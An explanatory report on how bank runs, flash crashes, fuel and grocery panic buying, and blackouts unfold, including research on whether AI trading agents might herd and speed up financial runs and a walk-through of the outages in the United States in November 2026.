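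Suppose a bank's strength, s, is the share of its depositors that it could pay early without failing. A depositor who withdraws $100 early gets all of it back. One who leaves it in earns $5 in interest if the bank survives and loses $20 if it fails. If everyone knew s exactly, any bank with a strength between 0 and 1 could have either a calm year or a run.

Now suppose each depositor estimates s with a small error. Anyone whose estimate is below zero withdraws, because the bank looks doomed whatever other people do. Someone whose estimate is just above zero realises that many others probably have estimates below zero, and withdraws too. The same reasoning applies to people with slightly higher estimates. In the other direction, people who think the bank could survive even if everyone withdrew will stay, which makes staying safer for people with slightly lower estimates. The two lines of reasoning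 meet at a single threshold, with depositors withdrawing if their estimates are below it and staying if they are above it.

A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold cannot tell whether it is higher or lower than other people's. Any share of withdrawals, from none to all, therefore seems equally likely, and the bank's chance of surviving is s. Waiting is worthwhile if

5s > 20(1 − s),

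which means s must be above 0.8. If the errors are very small, nearly everyone withdraws from a bank that could pay 79% of its depositors early, and hardly anyone withdraws from one that could pay 81%. A slight deterioration can thus have a sudden and enormous effect. Reducing the loss from $20 to $10 lowers the threshold to 67%, which is roughly how deposit insurance helps.

Morris and Shin showed that people may reasonably react to public news more strongly than its accuracy alone would justify, because it tells them what everyone else has heard as well as something about the bank. If public information is much more precise than people's private information, the single threshold disappears and both outcomes become possible again, so more openness does not always prevent a run.

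### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology start-ups and their investors. About 94% of its deposits by value were above the limit for government insurance. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and by the end of 2022 its unrecorded losses were nearly as large as its capital. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital.

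The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, uses this Federal Reserve figure as a benchmark for future runs. Customers had asked to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday by the time regulators closed the bank. No automated system had failed. Online banking worked as intended and let customers withdraw their money without queuing.

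Many people blamed social media for the speed of the run. Cookson, Fox and colleagues tested this with Twitter data in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023). Banks that people had discussed more on Twitter before the crisis lost more of their stock-market value during it, even after the researchers allowed for uninsured deposits and losses on bonds. Hour by hour, heavier discussion of a bank also predicted a fall in its share price. Negative tweets had a stronger effect when they came from people in the start-up community, who were likely to be depositors.

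However, share prices can fall without depositors withdrawing money, and people also tweet more about banks that are in trouble for other reasons. Payment records are more direct evidence of who withdrew money. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner found that 22 American banks suffered runs that month, although only two failed at the time. Large institutional depositors drove the runs, and they could have shared their worries in phone calls and private messages as easily as on Twitter.

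The same study gives good evidence that public information matters. Banks with runs tended to have weak finances, but many equally weak banks had no run. The banks that had runs were disproportionately publicly traded, so everyone could watch their share prices fall. Fast runs can happen without social media. In 1984, Continental Illinois lost about 30% of its deposits in ten days as large depositors moved money electronically. Social media probably helped spread the alarm in 2023, but the bank's losses and its few, closely connected customers made it unusually vulnerable.

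### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used an ordinary automated program that followed a simple rule. According to a joint report by two American market regulators, the program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

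High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then passed them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This inflated the volume that the selling program used to set its pace. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program like this sells 900 in the next. If traders double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived.

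Many other firms had systems that stopped trading when prices moved unusually fast, so buyers disappeared just as sales accelerated. The value of orders to buy the futures fell to less than 1% of its level that morning. At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic check at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Some buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to rise.

Individual shares took longer to recover, and a few traded for as little as a cent or as much as $100,000. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. Most prices were back to reasonable levels by 3 pm, and the index finished the day down 3.2%. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

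The selling program cannot fully explain the crash, because it sold fewer than half its contracts before the pause and the rest as the market stabilised and recovered. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with misleading the market that day by placing large sell orders and then cancelling them. Either way, prices could fall so far only because most of the usual buyers had stopped trading.

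The crash caused no lasting panic for three reasons. First, a share's price falls as people sell, so those who rush to sell get less and buyers get a bargain, whereas a bank pays depositors in full until it runs out of money, which rewards those who withdraw first. Second, the companies in the index were worth about as much at 3 pm as at lunchtime, while Silicon Valley Bank had made real losses. Third, the crash was so short that most savers heard about it only after prices had recovered.

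Flash crashes have so far done limited damage to the financial system, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Systemic Risk Board. Prices have recovered quickly, and only a few institutions have been affected. But prices do not always recover quickly. On 19 October 1987, programs that sold shares as prices fell contributed to a 22.6% drop in the Dow, which took almost two years to return to its earlier level. In the 2010 flash crash, the market had an hour left to recover before it closed. If trading had ended at the bottom, funds and lenders would have valued their holdings at those prices and might have demanded money from borrowers overnight.

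### How AI could change a run

AI could make a run more likely if many institutions' systems reached the same decision at once. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, tested one cause of this, herding, by repeating a classic experiment with language models in place of people. Traders act in turn, and each receives a private clue about whether an asset is valuable. The price already reflects earlier trades, so in the basic version a trader should follow the private clue rather than the crowd. The models followed their private clues more often than human participants had. They could still be led to herd when told to maximise profit in a situation where following others was profitable.

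The result is encouraging because it suggests that language models may be less likely than people to copy others without good reason. But the experiment gave each trader a separate clue. If 100 traders each have an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, the chance that most of them are wrong is far below one in 10,000. If they all rely on one model's reading of the same news, and that reading is also right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that all 100 are wrong, even if none of them copies another.

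Some automated trading systems already have much in common. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, a 2026 survey, analysed 15 academic trading systems that use language models and found that 13 depended on closed commercial models. Alejandro Lopez Lira of the University of Florida reported "very strange, correlated trading behaviour" in strategies generated by language models, according to Risk.net's *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*. Neither finding shows how much of a real market such systems control. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated markets in which language models replaced conventional trading algorithms, and likewise found that the risk depended heavily on how closely the models' actions were correlated.

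The way an automated system learns can also affect whether it joins a run. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of a simulated fund. Some used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions pay. These investors all withdrew, even when the fund could have survived everyone leaving. Staying had sometimes cost them everything, while leaving always brought a small return. After enough losses they stopped staying, so they could no longer learn when staying was safe.

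Language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund's condition was middling, identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations about one another, and their decisions became hard to predict. Giving each model a slightly different private signal about the fund made their expectations and actions more alike, as Goldstein and Pauzner's theory predicts. This would make the models easier to predict, but it would not always prevent a run, since they would all withdraw if the fund's condition fell below a threshold.

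AI could also speed up a run. In Danielsson's account, a bank's AI should stay in the market and perhaps buy if a shock looks mild, which steadies prices. If the bank's survival seems to be at stake, the AI should sell before others do. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while the slower Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. Danielsson argues that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Central banks still respond at human speed, so an AI that predicts help will come too late has more reason to sell early.

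This argument is stronger for markets than for ordinary deposits. Silicon Valley Bank failed in less than two days in 2023, and AI did not cause the run. Even if AI led depositors to decide sooner to leave a bank, payment system hours and transfer limits would still restrict how quickly they could move their money. Funcas thinks AI could plausibly make a run even faster than the one in 2023, but it presents this as a scenario, not a forecast.

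Opacity may be harder to deal with. Cecchetti and colleagues compare hidden uses of AI with the insurer AIG's risks in 2008, most of which even the firms that traded with it could not see. If nobody can tell which banks rely on a faulty model, lenders may avoid all of them, much as regulators grounded every 737 MAX.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes mathematically how AI agents that respond to one another could enlarge a shock. If 5% of agents sell because of their own information, and every ten that sell persuade another five, 10% end up selling. If every ten persuade eight, 25% end up selling. A crisis that made agents more inclined to follow others could therefore more than double the selling without any further bad news. Nagaraj and Lee, who also work at the Federal Reserve, call their numbers illustrative and leave later research to measure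 how strongly real agents influence one another.

There is also a proof that monitoring cannot remove the risk of irreversible harm, but it assumes that nobody can intercept the harmful action in time. The Flash Crash was reversible, so a five-second pause could help, but a payment that has left a failing bank is much harder to recover.

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) models how an attack on an AI supplier might spread through finance. The simulation connects 60 suppliers to 220 invented banks through about 2,500 service links, and connects the banks to one another through 1,400 loans and other exposures. The attack first disrupts services such as fraud checks, and the resulting losses then pass between banks. Most simulated attacks do modest damage, but a few do a great deal, and losses depend heavily on how quickly the supplier fixes the fault. Leytes works for NICE Actimize,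 which sells fraud-detection software to banks. The simulation makes this kind of crisis easier to picture, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is because the banks are invented.

Some in the industry are less worried. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, argues that existing controls on models and automated trading already manage many of these risks, although new uses of AI could outpace particular safeguards. The Flash Crash partly supports this view, since an ordinary control stopped the fall in futures without anyone having to identify its cause.

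An outage in an essential service may matter most when a crisis has already begun. Cecchetti and colleagues note that an AI failure in a power grid or telecoms network could stop digital payments and trading, and so cause a financial crisis. Danielsson adds that the timing of a failure matters more than its size. When a bank has an outage, as JPMorgan Chase did in November 2026, a customer waiting for a payment usually assumes the computers have failed. During a banking crisis, the same customer might think the bank has run out of money.

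### What people can hoard

People can start a run on fuel because they can store it, and each purchase leaves less for the next driver. Suppose drivers normally fill up every two weeks. On any given day, the average car has used half of its last refill. If every driver decides to fill up that day, petrol stations face a week's demand at once, although nobody is driving any further. Even a driver who knew that deliveries were normal would have good reason to join the queue, because the station may run out.

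Panic buying of petrol only partly resembles a bank run. Once drivers have filled their tanks, they have nowhere to put more petrol, and demand falls below normal while they use what they have. The fuel also still exists, though it may be in the wrong places, such as in thousands of parked cars when an ambulance has run out. A bank that sells investments cheaply to meet a run may be ruined, but a petrol station that sells out has made money and can reopen after the next delivery.

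Cash takes up little space and doesn't spoil, so there is almost no physical limit on how much people can hoard. By contrast, households can store fresh milk for only a few days and tinned food for months. A cash machine holding £100,000 can serve 1,250 people who withdraw £80 each, but only 400 who withdraw £250 each. An empty machine may alarm customers who see it, even if it doesn't threaten the bank that owns it.

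Electricity, internet access and flights are mostly used as they are produced, so a household that loses confidence in the grid cannot withdraw next month's electricity today. If it uses less, it leaves more for its neighbours, and a passenger who avoids flying leaves an empty seat. When one person stops using the service, others therefore have less reason to leave, which is the opposite of what happens in a bank run. People who distrust such a service look for a substitute or go without, and the provider loses business but does not run out of supply.

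There are exceptions. People can charge batteries and fill baths with water before an expected blackout. If a warning led the owners of a million electric cars to plug them in at 7 kW each, demand would rise by 7 GW, enough to strain many grids. Even without stockpiling anything, people can overload a mobile network by all trying to phone home at once. Machines can also disconnect from the grid at the same time for reasons unrelated to confidence, as Virginia's data centres did.

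Avoidance can also lead to more avoidance over a longer period. Suppose a power network has fixed costs of £1 billion a year and a million customers, who pay £1,000 each. If 100,000 of them install solar panels and batteries and leave, the rest must pay £1,111 each, which gives more of them a reason to leave. This could weaken the network over years, but regulators would have time to change the prices, unlike in the run on Silicon Valley Bank, when customers withdrew their money too quickly for regulators to respond in time.

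People who lose confidence in a service they cannot store may also stockpile a good that they can. Shoppers who stop trusting card payments may withdraw cash from banks they consider safe. A family that expects another blackout may buy petrol for a generator, and its neighbours may fill their cars because the pumps need electricity. An electricity failure could then cause a run on fuel even though refineries and tankers were working normally.

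## Do outages make people panic?

A fuel shortage can start even when every driver acts sensibly. Suppose a region has a million cars with 50-litre tanks, half full on average, and each car burns 4 litres a day, so petrol stations normally sell 4 million litres a day. If a worrying news report leads every driver to want a full tank by tomorrow night, they will need 33 million litres in two days. Of this, 8 million replaces what they burn, and the other 25 million is extra demand equal to more than six days' normal sales.

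The stations would run dry well before then. If they hold three days' sales, or 12 million litres, and deliveries continue as usual, they will be empty once 48% of drivers have filled up. They could also run dry if drivers started keeping their tanks three-quarters full on average instead of half full, which would take an extra 12.5 million litres. Each driver would have bought only 12.5 litres more than usual, enough to drive for three more days if deliveries did stop.

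### Two runs on petrol

The Colonial Pipeline runs more than 5,500 miles from Houston to New York Harbor and supplies about 45% of the motor fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, ransomware hit Colonial's business systems. The company itself took some systems offline "to contain the threat", according to its statement in McGraw Hill's *Gasoline Pipeline Hack Causes Fuel Shortage on East Coast* (2021). This shut the pipeline down from 7 to 12 May.

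Drivers then made the shortage much worse. On the fifth day, more than 1,000 stations in the Southeast reported running out, which analysts quoted by Fortune (2021) blamed mainly on unnecessary buying. A day later, about half or more of the stations in Georgia, Virginia and the Carolinas were dry, according to S&P Global (2021). After the pipeline restarted, Patrick De Haan, an analyst at the fuel-tracking company GasBuddy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that 75% of stations in Charlotte, North Carolina, were empty, although only two of the city's 25 suppliers had run out. Sales had jumped by 40–60%, and distributors could not load their lorries at the depot fast enough to keep up.

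De Haan probably went too far in calling the outages "nearly entirely a self-induced panic", because the shutdown also helped to empty stations. Suppose a station holds three days' normal sales and its deliveries fall by half. At normal demand, its stock falls by half a day's sales each day and lasts six days, long enough for the pipeline to restart. If demand rises by 50%, its stock falls by a full day's normal sales each day and runs out after three. With full deliveries, the same rise in demand would also take six days to empty the station.

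Officials asked people not to hoard, with little success. *Panicked Drivers in Southeast U.S. Swarm Pumps, Ignore Pleas to Stop Hoarding*, in Pipeline & Gas Journal, quotes one driver who said it was "first come first serve" and that people had to look out for themselves. Bussewitz and Tucker (2021) reported that long queues remained even after fuel was flowing again, because drivers were still buying more than they needed and deliveries took time to catch up.

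The British fuel shortage of September 2021 is a purer example, because deliveries hardly fell. Britain was short of lorry drivers, and BP had told the government in a private meeting that its petrol stations had only two thirds of their normal stock. The warning leaked on 23 September. ITV News' *HGV driver shortage* (2021) quoted a BP executive calling the situation "bad, very bad". On 24 September the transport secretary, Grant Shapps, told motorists to "carry on as normal". Guernsey Press' *‘Carry on as normal,’ Shapps urges drivers amid forecourt closures* (2021) reported that about 20 of BP's 1,200 stations had closed for lack of fuel. S&P Global's *UK moves to ease fuel shortages* (2021) reported that by the end of that weekend, two thirds of the nearly 5,500 stations in the independent retailers' association had no fuel.

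Government figures in Forecourt Trader show what happened at an average station.

| Day in September 2021 | Litres sold | Litres delivered | Stock at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 23 | 20,131 | 17,560 | 32% of capacity |
| Friday 24 | 35,937 | 17,740 | 20% |
| Saturday 25 | 24,097 | 16,651 | 15% |
| Sunday 26 | 17,705 | 17,460 | 16% |
| Monday 27 | 20,848 | 20,496 | 16% |
| Tuesday 28 | 20,888 | 22,732 | under 20% |

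On the Friday, the average station sold about 18,200 litres more than it received, and its stock fell by 12% of capacity. Its tanks therefore held about 150,000 litres when full, and it had begun the run with about 48,000, or three days' sales at the previous month's rate of roughly 16,100 litres a day. From Friday to Tuesday, the average station sold about 39,000 litres more than it would have at that rate, or 2.4 days' worth. This is well below the six days' worth in the million-car example, partly because many drivers stayed away and partly because empty stations had nothing to sell.

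*Consumer Welfare and Misallocation in Panic Buying of Gasoline* (Hofmann and Reinmuth, 2025) tracked the payment cards of about 675,000 people in England. In a normal five-day period, 51% bought fuel. In the first five days of the run on fuel, 65–70% of those in areas with few shortages did. Customers also bought 22–36% more per visit than usual. If a third more drivers buy fuel and each buys a third more than usual, sales rise by 78% without any driver doing anything remarkable.

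The shortage did the most harm to people who drove the most. In the worst areas, drivers who normally refuelled every five days were less likely than usual to get petrol, while those who would not have needed any for at least six days were 40% more likely to buy it. A run on one service can also weaken another. Hofmann and Reinmuth cite a British Medical Association survey in which 45% of doctors reported that refuelling problems had delayed staff and 29% reported absences.

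Most drivers who joined the queues had good reason to, given what they believed. The average wait in the worst areas was about 14 minutes, and prices rose by only a penny a litre. Hofmann and Reinmuth estimate from drivers' choices that the median driver would have waited more than five hours to be sure of using the car for the next five days, and that drivers saw only a 45% chance that stations would be restocked. The second figure is rough because the model assumes that everyone held the same belief. Still, deliveries never fell much below their usual level, so drivers seem to have acted fairly sensibly while being badly misinformed.

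The run faded within about two weeks. In the week to 10 October, fuel sales were 86% of their pre-pandemic level, compared with about 91% in the month before the run, and average stocks had risen to 37% of capacity. London and south-east England recovered more slowly. A tenth of stations there still had no fuel on 12 October, according to S&P Global's *UK's road fuel sales drop back after panic buying drains pumps* (2021).

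### A little more in each basket

Shoppers behaved similarly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2020) studied British households' purchase records in *Preparing for a pandemic*. They found that spending surged in the days before the first lockdown, but mainly in 30 of 138 product categories, such as soap and canned goods. The surge peaked on 14 March 2020, when spending was more than 80% above its January and February average for staple foods and more than 70% above it for household supplies, according to the Economics Observatory.

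Most of the rise in sales came from more households than usual buying products such as toilet rolls and pasta. The people newspapers showed with full trolleys accounted for little of it. If 36 in every 100 households buy pasta on a day when 20 normally would, sales rise by 80% even if each household buys the usual amount. A shop with only enough stock for 20 will run out, and a limit on packets per customer would make little difference. Households at every income level bought more, but *Preparing for a pandemic* found the largest increases among wealthier households, which can more easily afford to buy food in advance.

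Ntontis, Vestergren and colleagues (2022), in *Is it really “panic buying”?*, interviewed members of the public about this period. People who had bought extra said they were preparing for shortages or a long stay at home, cutting down on trips to the shops, or reacting to other people's stockpiling. They may have described their own motives generously, but the purchase records support their accounts, since a household that buys one more packet of pasta before a lockdown shows little sign of panic.

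These surges also tend to be short, since cupboards and petrol tanks fill up. According to *Reducing Panic Buying During Crisis Lockdowns*, research on 54 countries found that lockdown announcements led to bursts of buying that typically lasted 7–10 days.

### The objection from disaster research

Sociologists who study disasters have argued for decades that people hardly ever panic, by which they usually mean fleeing irrationally and without regard for others. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* says this usually happens only when people believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the exits seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Someone at home in a power cut meets none of these conditions. The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical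 importance.

Clarke (2002), a sociologist at Rutgers University, cites the American survey that found little chaos even in the German and Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) summarises research showing that survivors of disasters more often help one another than flee, and that they do much of the early rescue work before the emergency services arrive.

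Officials who expect panic can do harm. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) write that people in power can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They used examples such as the American anthrax attacks of 2001, and called their argument evocative rather than definitive. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looting, while people were still waiting on rooftops. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney and two colleagues later argued that exaggerated reports of lawlessness had led officials to treat survivors as a threat.

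This research is strong evidence that a big outage would not turn citizens into a mob, but it is weaker evidence against runs. The drivers in Charlotte were not fleeing from anything, and many would probably have stopped to help at a car crash on the way to the petrol station. Helping others also involves a different sacrifice in a shortage than after a flood or earthquake. Digging a neighbour out of the rubble takes some time and effort, but someone who leaves the last petrol for others may be unable to get to work.

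### Blackouts in New York

Two outages in New York City tested the sociologists' view more severely. On 9 November 1965, a wrongly set relay in Ontario started a blackout that spread across the north-eastern United States and cut power to about 30 million people. Much of New York had no power until the next morning. About 800,000 people were on the subway when the trains stopped. Strangers led one another out of tunnels, volunteers directed traffic, and there was little crime.

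New York City lost power again on the evening of 13 July 1977, after lightning struck transmission lines to the north. During the blackout, which lasted about 25 hours, looters and vandals damaged more than 1,600 shops, the fire service dealt with more than 1,000 fires, and the police arrested nearly 3,800 people.

The loss of electricity cannot explain the difference, because it happened both times. The 1965 blackout began at about 5:30 pm on a cool day, when many shopkeepers were still behind their counters. The 1977 blackout began after 9:30 pm in a heatwave, when most shops had closed. By then the city also had high unemployment and had laid off police officers in a financial crisis. In the blackout of August 2003, which was larger than either, New York was mostly calm again.

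People don't always cooperate during an outage. In the 1977 blackout, looters took advantage of the dark and the absence of police. This was not panic in either sense, because they were neither running for their lives nor stocking up for fear of shortages. An outage can therefore do serious social damage even if everyone expects the power to return the next day.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, power stations in Spain began to disconnect from the grid. Within about 90 seconds, Spain and Portugal had lost all power, according to Digital Substation. Nearly 60 million people live in the two countries. Portugal took 12 hours to restore its grid and Spain took 16.

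The expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that the failure had many interacting causes, including oscillations, weak voltage control, and generators that disconnected or cut their output rapidly. The panel attributed no part of the failure to AI. Automatic protection did contribute, because generators that disconnect when voltage is too high can raise it further for those still connected. The association's president told Euronews (2026) that the failure was a "perfect storm" with no single cause.

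In Madrid and Lisbon, people queued for bottled water, candles, batteries and radios. Many shops closed because their tills had stopped working, and others accepted only cash, which most people could not withdraw because the cash machines had no power. Passers-by directed traffic, and crowds gathered in squares and outside cafés. There was no widespread looting that night.

This calm fits the sociologists' view, but it is a weak test of whether people would start a run. With cash machines and most petrol pumps out of action, people had few ways to act on their fears. Most homes also had power again by the next morning, before families ran out of food. If the outage had lasted three days, with some shops and pumps running on generators but visibly too few of them, people might have been less patient.

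Rumours spread quickly on the day. One message falsely cited CNN as reporting that Russia had carried out a cyberattack on Europe's grid. Another story, attributed to the Portuguese grid operator, was that a rare atmospheric phenomenon had caused the outage. News organisations around the world repeated it before the operator denied having said it. These stories may have alarmed people, but they gave them no particular reason to buy anything, since neither included a warning that water or cash was about to run out.

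The blackout did more lasting damage to confidence in energy policy. Critics blamed Spain's dependence on wind and solar power and questioned its plan to close its nuclear plants. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the claim that too much renewable energy caused the collapse. People who believe that claim may still vote differently or buy a generator, but doing so does not worsen the immediate electricity supply.

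### False messages that move demand

An attacker might do more damage with a message that tells people what to do. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) studied a fake text message offering half-price electricity from 8 pm to 10 pm, when demand is already highest. If enough people moved their washing and car charging to those hours, they could overload local power lines.

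The researchers first asked 5,124 people recruited online how likely they would be to change their electricity use after receiving such a message, and to forward it to friends. They varied whether the message came from a stranger or a friend and whether it included a link. People were more willing to act when there was no link. Since people often overstate what they would do, the researchers also tried two more cautious ways of turning the answers into probabilities. Under the most cautious one, they assumed that a person who chose 5 out of 10 had a 12.5% chance of acting.

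The researchers then simulated how the message would spread among a million people. When the attacker sent it to between 10% and 30% of them, and recipients could forward it once, between 3.2% and 26.8% of the population did what it suggested. The range is wide mainly because the simulations varied how many people initially got the message and how far the researchers trusted the survey answers.

The last step was a model of London's grid. The real layout is secret, so Raman and colleagues assumed power lines follow the roads. They also assumed each line would disconnect if its load rose more than 10% above its usual peak. When 15% of homes had electric cars and the message was sent to 30% of people, between 5.6% and 100% of residents lost power in the model.

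A street of 100 homes shows why the result is so sensitive to how much extra load a line can carry. If each home draws 2 kW at the evening peak, the line carries 200 kW. If the line can carry 10% more than its usual peak, the limit is 20 kW of extra load. Three extra electric cars charging at 7 kW each add 21 kW, so the whole street loses power. If the line can carry 15% more, it takes five cars to cause the outage. In one of the London simulations, raising the limit from 10% to 15% cut the share of residents without power from 35.4% to 5.9%, and a limit of 20% cut it to 1.4%.

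A citywide blackout is therefore much less certain than the paper's title suggests. Real lines vary in how much spare capacity they have, and many can carry a moderate overload for some time. Raman and colleagues also left out any response by the power company. They argue that extra generation would not relieve the overloaded lines, and that a company might choose to cut off homes first anyway. But cutting off some homes for an hour is much milder than losing power across the city. The study makes local blackouts on heavily loaded streets plausible, which is a good reason for engineers to leave spare capacity for electric cars.

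The attack is also the opposite of a run, because the people who act on the message trust their electricity company and expect the power to stay on. A public that had lost confidence in official messages would be harder to fool this way, but also slower to believe a genuine warning. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, a companion study from 2021, applies similar reasoning to drivers who change their route after a false report.

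A picture that was probably AI-generated has already stopped a train service, though it did so by misleading the operator. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, someone posted a picture online that seemed to show a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it checked the bridge, which was undamaged, and 32 services ran late. Stopping the trains was the right decision, because an hour's delay does far less harm than a train falling into a river. But if operators stop trains whenever they see a convincing picture of damage, anyone with an image generator can delay a railway, and a hoaxer who sent pictures of 50 bridges could keep inspectors busy all day.

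### What turns calm into a run

People can hoard only what they can store. The best evidence comes from pandemic records, which let us compare goods that the same households bought in the same week. Demand jumped for soap and tinned food but hardly moved for most other products. In Spain, people could not store electricity, so they bought batteries.

Visible queues probably help a run to spread, but they may not start it. The Conversation's *Fuel shortages* describes how motorists who find one station empty drive to the next and empty that too, and how news of the shortage then brings out more buyers. Yet Hofmann and Reinmuth found that the initial jump in British sales did not depend on any local characteristic they measured, which suggests that drivers were reacting to the national news. The fill level of stations' tanks explained much more about where petrol ran out, accounting for about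 42% of the variation in shortages. Long queues also put some drivers off.

A believable end date removes much of the reason to rush. Hofmann and Reinmuth point out that people who are sure the petrol station will have fuel tomorrow don't need to queue today, whatever others do. A bank run is different, because whether any money is left depends on what other depositors do. A promise of fuel has to cover people's own petrol station, though. Colonial said it expected to restore most service by the end of the week, but drivers kept queuing even after the pipeline restarted, because their own stations were still empty.

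British officials had daily figures that might have helped, since they showed that deliveries held up throughout and exceeded sales on the fifth day. The department responsible announced that it would resume weekly publication from 7 October, almost two weeks after the worst day. In *Transparency of data related to fuel stock levels*, Humpherson (2021), the head of the statistics regulator, welcomed the change. Publishing earlier could also have done harm, because the same figures showed stocks falling by more than half in two days.

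Distrust of officials is harder to separate from distrust of other shoppers. The American driver who spoke of "first come first serve" may well have believed that the pipeline would soon reopen and still expected other people to take the petrol first. Official reassurance does not relieve that worry and can add to it. Hofmann and Reinmuth cite research from Japan in which messages correcting a rumour of toilet paper shortages in 2020 increased demand. People who had never believed the rumour learned from the correction that others might.

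Australia had a similar experience in March 2026, after war in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. The government said fuel shipments were arriving on schedule, but drivers queued and filled jerry cans, according to The Star's *Australians feel petrol pinch as panic buying drives shortages* (2026). In Josh Wilson's *Interview with Patricia Karvelas* (2026), the assistant energy minister said people had bought far more fuel than usual but were not using more. Another minister, Andrew Leigh, compared the buying to a bank run in an interview on the Australian Treasury's website (2026). At the time, at least 166 service stations had no fuel, and six tankers had failed to get through, though suppliers had found replacements.

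The Australian case adds a motive that was missing in Britain. Tim Neal, a researcher on panic buying, told The Nightly that people had first stocked up because they expected prices to rise (*Chris Bowen warns fuel shortages across Australia as panic-buying hits petrol stations*). A driver with that motive might fill a jerry can even if they believed what the government said about supply. By June, the share of stations without fuel had returned to its usual 1–2%, the energy minister said in the Sydney Times.

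By contrast, RFE/RL's *Russian Fuel Shortages Trigger Fights, Public Anger* (2026) reported frequent videos of fist fights at Russian petrol stations that summer, while the Kremlin insisted that the energy system was resilient. The shortage was real and getting worse, so drivers were right not to rely on the Kremlin's reassurance, and the fights are not evidence that people panic without cause.

A partial failure may be more likely to cause panic buying than a complete one. A blackout shuts down tills, pumps and cash machines together, so people can do little but wait. If the software that schedules fuel deliveries failed instead, the pumps would still work and drivers could see the queues. The company might not know for days when deliveries would return to normal. If the stations held three days' fuel, drivers could empty them before engineers found the fault.

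## The American outages of November 2026

Within about a week in November 2026, Americans had trouble with office email, air travel, bank transfers and app stores. Most of these services came back within hours, and the power stayed on and the shops stayed open throughout. Anyone who feared worse to come had the time and the means to prepare. Some people suspected AI or a foreign attacker. The week therefore shows how a nervous public reacts when several services fail close together.

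### What failed and when

Microsoft's office services failed first, and customers around the world lost Outlook email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. Reporters disagree about when this began. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, say Wednesday 11 November. Their colleagues Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) had already corrected their story, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, to say Thursday 12 November. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, gives 12 to 14 November, so the later date has more support.

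| Date in November | What failed | Cause given by the company or government |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | Microsoft 365 | A failed server upgrade, which the company traced to a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
| 13 | Air traffic control network | A flood of messages after a contractor installed a new device |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in a hardware system on the bank's premises |
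| 16 | United Airlines | An internal system outage |
| 17 | Apple's App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 | Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 | An internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, or more specifically security patches |

These failures varied greatly in importance. The air traffic failure stopped departures across the country, and JPMorgan's failure delayed payments for customers of several banks. United held its departing flights for about an hour and a half. Marriott's guests had trouble signing in, and the NSA's network carries classified messages that the public never sees. A list of seven outages sounds alarming partly because a hotel's login problem and a nationwide halt in departures each count as one.

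### How one device grounded the country

The FAA regulates aircraft and runs American air traffic control. At about 3:30 pm Eastern time on Friday 13 November, controllers began intermittently losing radar and radio signals at 17 of its 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. According to *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026), the problem affected both primary and backup lines. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a nationwide ground stop, which halts departures. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026).

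Traffic resumed at 8:15 pm, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The stop had lasted four and three-quarter hours, so some reports give "more than four hours" and others "about five". It was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

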